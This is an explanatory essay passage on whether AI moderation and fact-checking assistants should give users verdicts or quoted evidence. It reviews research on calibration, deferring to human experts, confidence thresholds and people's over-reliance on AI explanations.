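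Majumdar and colleagues tested newer general models on random Bluesky posts, using the platform's full policy of about 3,000 words. The best, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system and 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its precision was 0.55 and its recall 0.67. Only 2.7% of the posts were harmful, so for 100,000 posts these rates imply the following:

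| | Harmful posts found | Harmful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 | about 1,800 | about 900 | about 1,500 |
| Bluesky's system | about 300 | about 2,400 | none |

These figures are rough, because the sample of 1,000 posts contained only 27 harmful ones. Even so, they support using verdicts to find posts that would otherwise go unnoticed much more strongly than they support deleting posts automatically, because nearly half of the posts that Gemini flagged were acceptable.

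### The threshold behind a yes or no

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but a moderator can't tell from a plain "yes" what probability the assistant required. Dreyfuss and Hoong's results show how much the threshold matters. With thresholds of 30% and 70%, their specialists did about as well as with no AI.

Part of the answer is to base the verdict on a calibrated probability and let the forum set the threshold. It could require 50% to remove a post and 90% to ban its author. The moderator would still have the benefit of a simple yes or no, but the forum would have chosen how much confidence a yes requires. Some systems make the threshold an explicit setting. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that compares a post with past cases, takes a vote among the most relevant ones, and applies a label if the vote passes a threshold. The platform can then change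 its policy by editing the collection of cases.

A probability still assumes a base rate, but the moderator can correct for that if the developer publishes it:

odds in this queue = odds given by the model × (base-rate odds in this queue / base-rate odds the model assumed)

For the cycling post, this converts odds of 8 to 1 among reported posts into odds of 8 to 19 in the spot checks. This works if breaches in one queue resemble those in the other, and the same is true of acceptable posts. It also needs a starting probability, but gpt-oss-safeguard returns a label with reasoning. A forum could estimate the probability by running the model many times on each post, as Jain and colleagues did, but it would lose much of the saving in time and money.

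Changing the threshold doesn't help when the disagreement is about what the rule means. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two models sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. The model that labelled the post rude tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the other cited the exceptions. Two assistants could disagree about the cycling post in the same way, one citing the ban on pursuing members and the other the permission to criticise them harshly. The moderator can't see why they disagree without knowing which part of the rule each one applied.

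## The case for choosing between passages and a verdict item by item

A third view is that the assistant should choose between passages and a verdict for each item. Passages help most with borderline posts and disputed rules, while verdicts help most when the model is more accurate than the reader. A moderator may meet both situations within ten minutes. The choice would depend on how confident the model is, what kind of criterion it is applying, what the reader knows, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

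### A simple rule

Suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that readers follow any verdict they get. If the assistant returns a verdict, the chance of a correct decision is the model's expected accuracy on that item, c. If it returns passages, the chance is the reader's accuracy with those passages, r, but reading them takes time. Let k be the cost of that time, measured in accuracy. The assistant should then return a verdict when:

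c > r − k

A k of 0.03 means the forum would accept three more wrong decisions per 100 posts to spare its moderators the reading. If reading takes 33 seconds per post, the forum values a correct decision at about 18 minutes of a moderator's time.

If the model's confidence is calibrated, it can stand in for c. Here is the rule applied to three posts:

| Post | Model's confidence (c) | Reader's accuracy (r) | r − k | Answer form |
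| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain insult | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Verdict |
| A sarcastic reply | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | Verdict, narrowly |
| A possible joke between friends | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Passages |

The moderator would judge the sarcastic reply slightly better than the model, but not by enough to justify reading the passages. Across the three posts, always returning a verdict averages 0.78, and so does always returning passages, once we subtract a penalty for reading. Choosing for each post averages 0.83.

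Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system that can either classify an item or hand it to an expert makes the fewest mistakes if it hands over every item on which the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for a penalty each time the system asks the expert, which gives the rule above. The expert may know things that the model doesn't. With several experts, the best choice is whoever is most likely to be right, according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022). A forum could therefore send a post to the moderator who knows the people involved.

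The answer can change when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the model is 80% confident that the sarcastic reply breaks the rule, a breach leads to a ban, and a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed breach. Suppose also that the moderator is right 82% of the time about breaches and acceptable posts alike. If a missed breach costs 1, the expected costs are:

| What the assistant returns | Expected cost |
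| --- | --- |
| "Breach" | 0.20 × 9 = 1.80 |
| "No breach" | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Passages | 0.18 × (0.20 × 9 + 0.80 × 1) + 0.03 = 0.50 |

Passages are now clearly the best choice for a post that narrowly got a verdict when the mistakes were equally bad.

How bad each kind of error is matters in real decisions too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined a tool that scores the risk posed by people awaiting trial and makes recommendations to judges. Judges alone did better than the tool alone if a false positive was about as bad as a false negative, or worse. The study also estimated that judges should see the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for committing a new crime were relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence.

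### What the rule needs

The rule depends on two estimates, and it can fail badly if either is wrong.

If the model is overconfident, the assistant returns verdicts it should have withheld. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked models which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. An error of 20 points would raise the model's confidence about the possible joke from 0.58 to 0.78. The moderator would then get a verdict with a 58% chance of being right, instead of passages that would have given them a 75% chance.

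GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the problem persists. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that every language model it tested was confident but did little better than chance when judging prose without a reference answer.

The reader's accuracy is harder to estimate, so designers often use a single confidence threshold for every item, which amounts to assuming that readers are equally accurate on all of them. In the three examples, the moderator's average accuracy is about 81%, which suggests a threshold of 78% after allowing for the effort of reading. Suppose the model is 70% confident about a post in Dutch, and a moderator who knows little Dutch would be right 55% of the time. Under this threshold, the post goes to the moderator, who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. In another thread, the model is 90% confident, but the moderator knows both members and would be right 98% of the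 time. Because 90% is above the threshold, the model gives a verdict, although the moderator should have decided.

Asking readers how sure they are doesn't solve this, because people are often poor judges of their own accuracy. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated it from their decisions instead. The task was to predict from demographic and job details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year:

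1. Each participant judged a small number of cases.
2. The system inferred the rules that the participant seemed to follow.
3. The participant corrected those rules.
4. For each new case, the system found similar cases with known answers and worked out how often the participant's rules would have got them right.

In an experiment with 293 people, participants relied on the model more appropriately with designs that used both this estimate and the model's confidence than with the model's confidence alone, especially when the model was wrong.

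It would be much harder to write down the rules a moderator follows when reading an argument between cyclists. A forum could more easily track each moderator's accuracy on broad types of post, though that would miss differences within each type. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) notes that estimates of an expert's accuracy also need to be calibrated. These estimates can go out of date, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

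Using the rule may make the estimates less accurate. If moderators get passages only when the model is unsure, they will mostly decide difficult posts, and their record on ordinary posts will overstate how well they do. They may also realize that getting passages means the model was unsure, and read them differently.

### Pass, fail or review

MIT Solve, a programme that selects and supports projects tackling social problems, screens applications with a simpler system. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, according to its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. Reading them all would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each, but the system halved the screening time.

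MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates the probability that an application will advance to the next round, then labels it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide the applications labelled "To Review", and an assistant that quotes passages would fit well at that stage.

With three categories, the designer can demand more certainty for one verdict than for the other. Solve was especially careful about failing applications, because a wrongly passed application gets another review, while a wrongly failed one is eliminated. When staff audited 80 of the tool's decisions, they agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed. In the other two, it had failed an application that staff passed, but after reconsidering, they decided the tool had been right about one.

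The caution made more work for staff, who rejected between 59% and 73% of the applications marked for review, depending on the subject. Solve is therefore considering stricter cutoffs. Failing all of these applications automatically would have overruled staff on between 27% and 41% of them, but only 3% reached the semi-finals. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the tool is supposed to agree with the screeners or to find the eventual winners.

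The tool's reasons can also be wrong when its verdict is right. When staff agreed that an application should fail, they thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong 53% of the time. Solve doesn't yet use those reasons in feedback to applicants. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a separate field experiment, studied AI-assisted screening of Solve's applications.

### A threshold with a guarantee

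Solve chose its cutoffs by testing and tuning the tool. Jung and colleagues' method sets a threshold that guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. A forum that wanted its moderators to agree with at least 90% of the assistant's verdicts could use it like this:

1. Moderators label a random sample of posts. The main experiments used 500 labelled items.
2. The forum starts with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model disagrees with the moderators on posts above it.
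3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
4. It lowers the threshold in steps and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds 10%.
5. From then on, the assistant returns verdicts only on posts above that threshold.

Using the upper limit protects the forum against a lucky sample. Suppose 300 of the labelled posts are above a threshold of 0.90, and the model's verdict differs from the moderators' on 27 of them. The disagreement rate in the sample is only 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5%, so the forum can't use this threshold.

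Jung and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each dataset, with a different random sample each time. They designed it to reach its target in at least 90% of runs.

| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target agreement | 90% | 85% |
| Runs reaching the target when taking GPT-4's confidence at face value | 42% | 0.1% |
| Runs reaching the target with the full method | 91% | 91% |
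| Items that got a verdict with the full method | 56% | 63% |

The guarantee held, but well over a third of items got no verdict. "Escalate" in the title means passing an item to a stronger model, not to a person. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first isn't confident enough. If none of the models is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a forum could return passages instead.

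Other researchers have since varied the method. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a confidence estimate learned from data helped the method reach its targets more often on four datasets. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its confidence is low, and flags the item for human review if that doesn't help. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a system that gives a shortlist of answers and names a single one only when it can certify that answer as reliable. For a yes-or-no question, a shortlist containing both answers doesn't help, so the reader would still need passages.

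The guarantee applies to the verdicts as a group and depends on future posts resembling the labelled ones. It also doesn't reflect how accurately the reader would have judged the posts. Moderators who would judge a set of posts with 97% accuracy gain little from verdicts guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

### Letting people choose where the model may act

Moderators can also decide in advance which posts the model may judge. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 crowdworkers. Most of them searched real comments, looked at the model's predictions, and chose keywords to identify comments on which they trusted the model. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the model predicted that it was toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment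 containing the keyword.

The researchers trained the model on comments from Wikipedia and tested it there and on Reddit. On both sites, the crowdworkers' rules made its reports more precise than if it had classified every comment. On Wikipedia, the combination was also more precise than ordinary keyword rules. One of the most useful keywords there was "you". It would fail as an ordinary rule, but the model was good at detecting when "you" was part of an attack.

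On Reddit, the combination was no better than ordinary keyword rules. The model was much weaker there, and even at a confidence threshold of 0.93, about two of every five comments it reported were acceptable. People who also saw explanations, including a list of the words the model relied on most, chose less precise sets of keywords than those who saw only its predictions. People can therefore choose where to trust a model without calibrated confidence, but they have to notice where it fails.

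The cycling forum could let the assistant return verdicts on insults and threats, but only passages when the question is whether someone is pursuing another member. With a current language model, moderators could write that instruction as a sentence instead of a list of keywords. The model would then have to judge which posts the sentence covers, and could get that wrong too.

### When people disagree about the criterion

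There is good reason to treat pursuit differently. When the question is whether a sentence gives the correct date of a battle, calibrated confidence of 97% means that about 3 in 100 such verdicts are wrong. When people disagree about what the criterion means, the same confidence may mean only that the model can predict the majority view. If several people labelled an item, Jung and colleagues define the correct label as the one most of them chose.

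Suppose 70% of experienced moderators think that a promise to follow Dana into every thread counts as pursuit, and the model is 97% confident that most of them think so. A random moderator has a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority. The simple rule therefore compares 0.97 with 0.67 and returns a verdict by a wide margin. It treats the other 30% as inaccurate readers, when they may reasonably interpret the moderation rule differently.

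Jung and colleagues estimate confidence in a way that reduces this problem. In one version, the model imitates several annotators, using examples of each one's past choices, and averages the results. If the imitations disagree, confidence falls. On chatbot answers, they used a simpler version based on a single label per item, and the system still tended to withhold verdicts where people disagreed. On average, 82% of human annotators sided with the majority on the items it didn't judge, compared with 90% on the items it did, so about one annotator in ten still disagreed with the majority on items that got a verdict.

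A designer should therefore consider the criterion before the model's confidence. Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant-Making*, report that AI was most reliable on basic requirements, such as whether a proposal included the required elements or matched a stated geographic focus. They suggest leaving judgments of potential impact and innovation to people. MIT Solve likewise used its tool only in the first round, where it considers decisions "relatively objective".

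The assistant should return passages about pursuit rather than a verdict until the cycling forum's moderators agree on what "repeatedly pursue" covers, even if it is 97% sure how most of them would vote.

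## Does seeing a verdict make people accept wrong ones?

A forum can show verdicts freely and save moderators reading time if they catch most of the wrong ones. But if moderators tend to follow whatever they see, the forum will repeat the model's mistakes. Passages could mislead people too, so the useful comparison is people's error rate with each answer form on items the model got wrong.

### Status displays and command displays

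Aviation researchers studied a similar question about cockpit displays about 25 years ago. In a simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches that involved icing. Nine had no display, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that recommended how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with no display, and the command display hurt performance more than the status display.

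The status display differs somewhat from a set of quotations because it gave pilots a conclusion about what was wrong with the aircraft. That may be why an inaccurate display also did harm.

A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems in each one by how much they automated. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The pattern was much stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that select an action. An assistant makes the same move from analysis to action when, instead of quoting a post, it gives a verdict that decides what happens to the post.

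The −0.90 is less solid than it looks, since apparently only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from a wrong verdict, because it leaves people with no answer instead of a bad one. And the effect may not extend to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended the meta-analysis and replied that the simulator study had not tested the effect properly. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

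### An assistant with removable parts

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test with a language model. Their assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they trained on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It checked sentences that Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Given a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it would work like this:

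1. It splits the sentence into claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant share of what a person needs each day.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It quotes the most relevant lines word for word, such as health advice that adults need 40 mg a day and a database entry giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and rates the claim.
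5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence, and the researchers took the majority label as the correct answer.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The main results concern these 280, because a sensible system would pass them to a person. The assistant was less accurate on them than people working alone, which makes them a hard test for any kind of help.

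The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistance, one saw only search results, and one saw search results with the quoted evidence. A "debate" group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite ratings. The other six saw different combinations of written reasons, verdict and confidence. Everyone could also search the web, and the groups with assistance read several warnings that the assistance could be misleading.

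| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasons and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the other two numbers in that row. The 45% is likewise what the rest of its row implies.)

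Evidence helped raters when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The model's research was apparently often better than its conclusion, although raters also had the full search results and could look further.

Adding reasons and a verdict made people considerably more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, they relied on it too much and misjudged about 16 more sentences in every 100 than people with no help.

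The overall advantage of evidence is less certain than the difference in where people made mistakes. Evidence was the only form of help that beat no assistance by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers made nine such comparisons, so one could plausibly be significant by chance. Overall accuracy also didn't differ significantly between evidence and the full output. In evidence's favour, raters scored 75.1% when the researchers repeated that condition with 264 people, some of whom had taken part before.

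### Was it the verdict or the reasons?

The results for a verdict on its own are less clear. When the model was wrong, people who saw a verdict with a confidence figure did significantly worse than people with no help. People who saw only the verdict, or only reasons without a verdict, also did worse, but not significantly.

The most likely reading is that a bare verdict does some harm and a verdict with reasons does more. The estimated effects in the conditions that missed significance were equivalent to a fall from 61.5% to between 53% and 57%. The significant effect, for a verdict with confidence, was equivalent to a fall to about 53%. With around 72 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish these effects reliably. Other experiments test whether reasons can be written so that they expose a wrong verdict.

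Debate and search results alone had little effect in either direction. People were 64.9% accurate with debate and 68.7% accurate with search results, neither significantly different from working unaided. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both. Debate also gave people twice as much to read as any other form of help.

### How often the model has to be right

The full output did badly on these 280 sentences partly because the model was wrong about so many of them. Compared with evidence alone, it gained about 7 points when the model was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, the best option would change with the model's error rate:

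| Share of items the model gets wrong | Reader with evidence | Reader with evidence, reasons and verdict | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 25% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 10% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

The forum makes the most accurate decisions by giving moderators evidence when the model is wrong on 40% of items, and by accepting the model's verdict without asking them when it is wrong on 10%. Showing moderators everything is the most accurate option only when the model's error rate is close to 25%, and then by less than a percentage point.

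This calculation is rough. People would presumably do better on easier items whatever they saw, and a forum may want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy. Still, on these numbers, choosing whether to show the reader passages or a verdict for each item looks better than the common design of showing both, along with reasons.

### Passing only the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues then tried such a system. It used the model's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote of several raters on the other 280.

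| Who judged the 280 | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Compared with the model alone, routing to unaided people corrected about 30 more sentences overall, and giving people evidence corrected nearly 40 more. Both improvements were statistically significant.

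Two features of the design probably inflate these results. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best accuracy on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to check it on. The people with evidence also rated later than the unaided people, and many had practised in earlier rounds. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the evidence group's high score.

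### When raters get better

A third wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, raters from the same pool had done more fact-checking, and unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Overall accuracy was now 90.3% when those sentences went to unaided people and 90.5% when they went to people with evidence. So practice alone may account for much of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, although the later figures rest on fewer ratings per sentence.

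Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters, but the full output with confidence significantly reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Skilled readers make more correct judgements on their own, so a doubtful verdict can lead them to change more right answers to wrong ones. An experienced moderator might therefore gain little from quoted lines they would have found anyway, but could still do worse on the hardest posts when given a verdict and reasons.

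Evidence didn't save time either. In the second wave, raters were slower with every form of assistance than with none, and slowest with search results alone. Without assistance, these raters were free to skip reading, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether assistance would save time for a moderator who would otherwise have to read a whole thread.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. Those who got at least 80% of their ratings right received a bonus that doubled their hourly pay. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the model had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw evidence, reasons and a verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus, so they evidently didn't check the model enough.

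### Checking an answer that is already there

In many tools, the reader's job is to approve a verdict already on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied what should be shown alongside that verdict. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One article described efforts to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland. The right answer for the technology used there was camera traps, and the wrong one was drones with thermal cameras.

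Every participant saw the AI's answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could check them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third group against an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
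| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last two rows follow from the ones above them, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but people with an explanation accepted wrong answers about three times as often as people with passages. In 100 answers, the explanation group would have accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers and rejected one or two right ones, while the passages group would have accepted about 6 wrong answers and rejected about 11 right ones.

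Whether wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one depends on what happens to the answers afterward. Someone can recheck a rejected answer, but an accepted error stays in the dataset and nobody has a reason to revisit it. Readers would be more accurate overall with explanations than with passages if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, which is close to the break-even point in Jain and colleagues' results. Even then, readers given explanations would accept most of the wrong answers.

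People who saw the explanation put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the passages group and 4.1 in the full-article group. They didn't report trusting the explanation itself more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. They were as confident in their judgements as everyone else, so a moderator in this position wouldn't feel that they were deferring to anything.

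Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. This made explanations look especially dangerous, because people thought they were reading an independent check. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers left those explanations in. Without them, people would probably have accepted even more errors.

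Passages also had a weakness. All three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as where a study took place. On answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the passages group was not quite significant. People with passages also accepted fewer of these answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it. A moderator deciding whether someone has repeatedly pursued Dana has much the same problem, because the evidence is spread over several threads.

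### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to ask for an answer. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

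About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short rationale. These participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The second figure overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower, and 71.0% when it was right.

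Those averages include puzzles where people never opened the chat. If people who opened it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, a wrong answer cut their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%. The real loss was probably smaller, because people who dislike effortful thinking opened the chat more often and may have been worse at the puzzles anyway.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% among people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

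In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. Each person also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected, when people opened the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
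| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers. People also rejected right answers less often, so they hadn't merely become more suspicious. But the incentives improved accuracy more when people worked alone than when they had access to a wrong chatbot. Without the incentives, people were about 12 points less accurate with the wrong chatbot than alone, and with the incentives they were about 19 points less accurate. That difference could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. Still, there is no sign that the incentives reduced this loss in accuracy.

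The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Jain and colleagues' bonus didn't reduce over-reliance, which suggests that feedback may matter more, but the tasks were very different. Feedback would be hard to provide on a forum. A moderator who wrongly deletes a post might find out days later, if the author appeals, and might never find out about a threat they left up.

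In a third experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with no time limit but followed wrong answers about as often, 72.3% of the time compared with 74.6%.

### Crowdworkers, planted errors and older models

Most people in these experiments were members of the public, paid a small sum to judge content that didn't matter to them. Irons and colleagues note that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an explanation. A moderator may also know the people in a thread and has to answer for the decision. But skill alone doesn't seem to be enough protection, since the practised raters in Jain and colleagues' third wave were the ones whose overall accuracy fell when they saw the full output.

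Irons and colleagues planted errors because their model extracted all 15 answers correctly. They asked it for plausible wrong answers, then edited these to match the style of the right ones. Planted errors fall on easy and hard items alike. Jain and colleagues used real errors, and unaided people did about 10 points worse on the sentences the model had got wrong. Readers who can spot a planted error, such as a drone in an article about camera traps, may therefore miss the mistakes a good model actually makes.

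Errors were also very common in all three studies, affecting 30% to 50% of the items. Automation researchers have long associated complacency with systems that rarely fail. If an assistant is wrong about one post in 50, moderators may stop checking and accept more of its wrong verdicts than these experiments suggest. Steven Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that his own experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully describe how people use AI.

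These experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a small open model from OpenAI, all much weaker than the best current models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, and fewer items would need to go to a person. But a system that routes items by the model's confidence would still send people the ones the model does worst on, and the case for hiding its verdict on those items could be as strong as before. None of these experiments shows whether people are more likely to accept wrong verdicts from a stronger model.

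All three tasks had settled answers, so they also can't show how a verdict affects a moderator who reads "repeatedly pursue" differently from the model. None of Jain and colleagues' ten groups saw quoted evidence with a yes-or-no verdict but no written reasons, although a forum that wanted both passages and a verdict might well try that combination first.

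## Do written reasons help people catch a wrong verdict?

A bare "yes" gives a moderator nothing to check. If the assistant adds that the poster "has already followed Dana into two threads", the moderator can open those threads and reject the verdict if Dana followed the poster instead. The hope is that the reasons will hold up if the verdict is right but not if it is wrong. For this to help, a reader who doesn't already know the answer has to be able to see what is wrong with a bad reason, which is hard because language models can argue fluently for either answer.

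### More acceptance, right or wrong

In early experiments, people who saw a model's answer with an explanation were often more accurate than people working alone. This is weak evidence for explanations, because the models were usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

To remove this advantage, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured how accurately people classified reviews as positive or negative and answered logic questions, then selected items on which the model was about as accurate as people. When a person and a model are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements. A person who follows the model more often, without being able to tell when it is right, therefore corrects as many decisions as they make wrong.

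People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not increase that improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations written by a language model have had similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

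Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than people who saw none, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on how often people followed the model, and people took longer to decide after reading them. So a forum can't keep people from following wrong verdicts by having its assistant write in a neutral tone. Telling participants after every decision whether they had been right didn't prevent this either.

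Written reasons can also lead people to rely less on what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, a 2025 experiment, people had relevant information that the model lacked. Seeing the model's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them trust it more and agree with it more often, and they used their own information less. A moderator who knows that Dana and the poster ride together every Sunday might give that less weight after reading a confidently worded paragraph about pursuit.

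### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people in such experiments were often making a reasonable choice when they accepted the AI's answer. Checking takes effort, and people have little reason to check an explanation if that is as hard as doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives an earlier reading comprehension experiment as an example. People could check the model's work by reading the text themselves or by examining the model's summary and explanation, and Vasconcelos considered both equally hard.

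Their cost-benefit model compares the ways in which a reader could reach a decision. In a simplified form, each one is worth:

(chance of a correct decision × value of a correct decision) − effort

Suppose a moderator would spend up to 300 seconds to correct a decision they knew was wrong, and the assistant's verdicts are right 80% of the time.

| What the moderator does | Chance of being right | Effort | Worth |
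| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the verdict | 80% | 0 s | 240 s |
| Reads every relevant thread | 97% | 240 s | 51 s |
| Reads an argument, then every thread to check it | 97% | 255 s | 36 s |
| Checks quotations that link to the threads | 95% | 20 s | 265 s |

The moderator does best by checking the quotations if the assistant provides them. If it provides only an argument, the moderator does best by accepting the verdict, because checking the argument's claims about the threads means reading them. The reasons don't mislead the moderator in this example, but they leave checking too much work to be worthwhile.

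People also have less reason to check the verdicts of a more accurate model. If the verdicts were right 95% of the time, following them would be worth 285 seconds, and the moderator would be better off ignoring even the quotations.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. A route drawn on a maze is much easier to check than to find, because you only have to look for a place where it crosses a wall. The results fit the model well:

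- When the task was harder, people used the explanations, and over-reliance fell compared with seeing only the AI's answer.
- When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more.
- When a correct answer earned a bonus, over-reliance fell.
- People gave up money to have the AI's help on harder tasks, or to have an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

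From this, the researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

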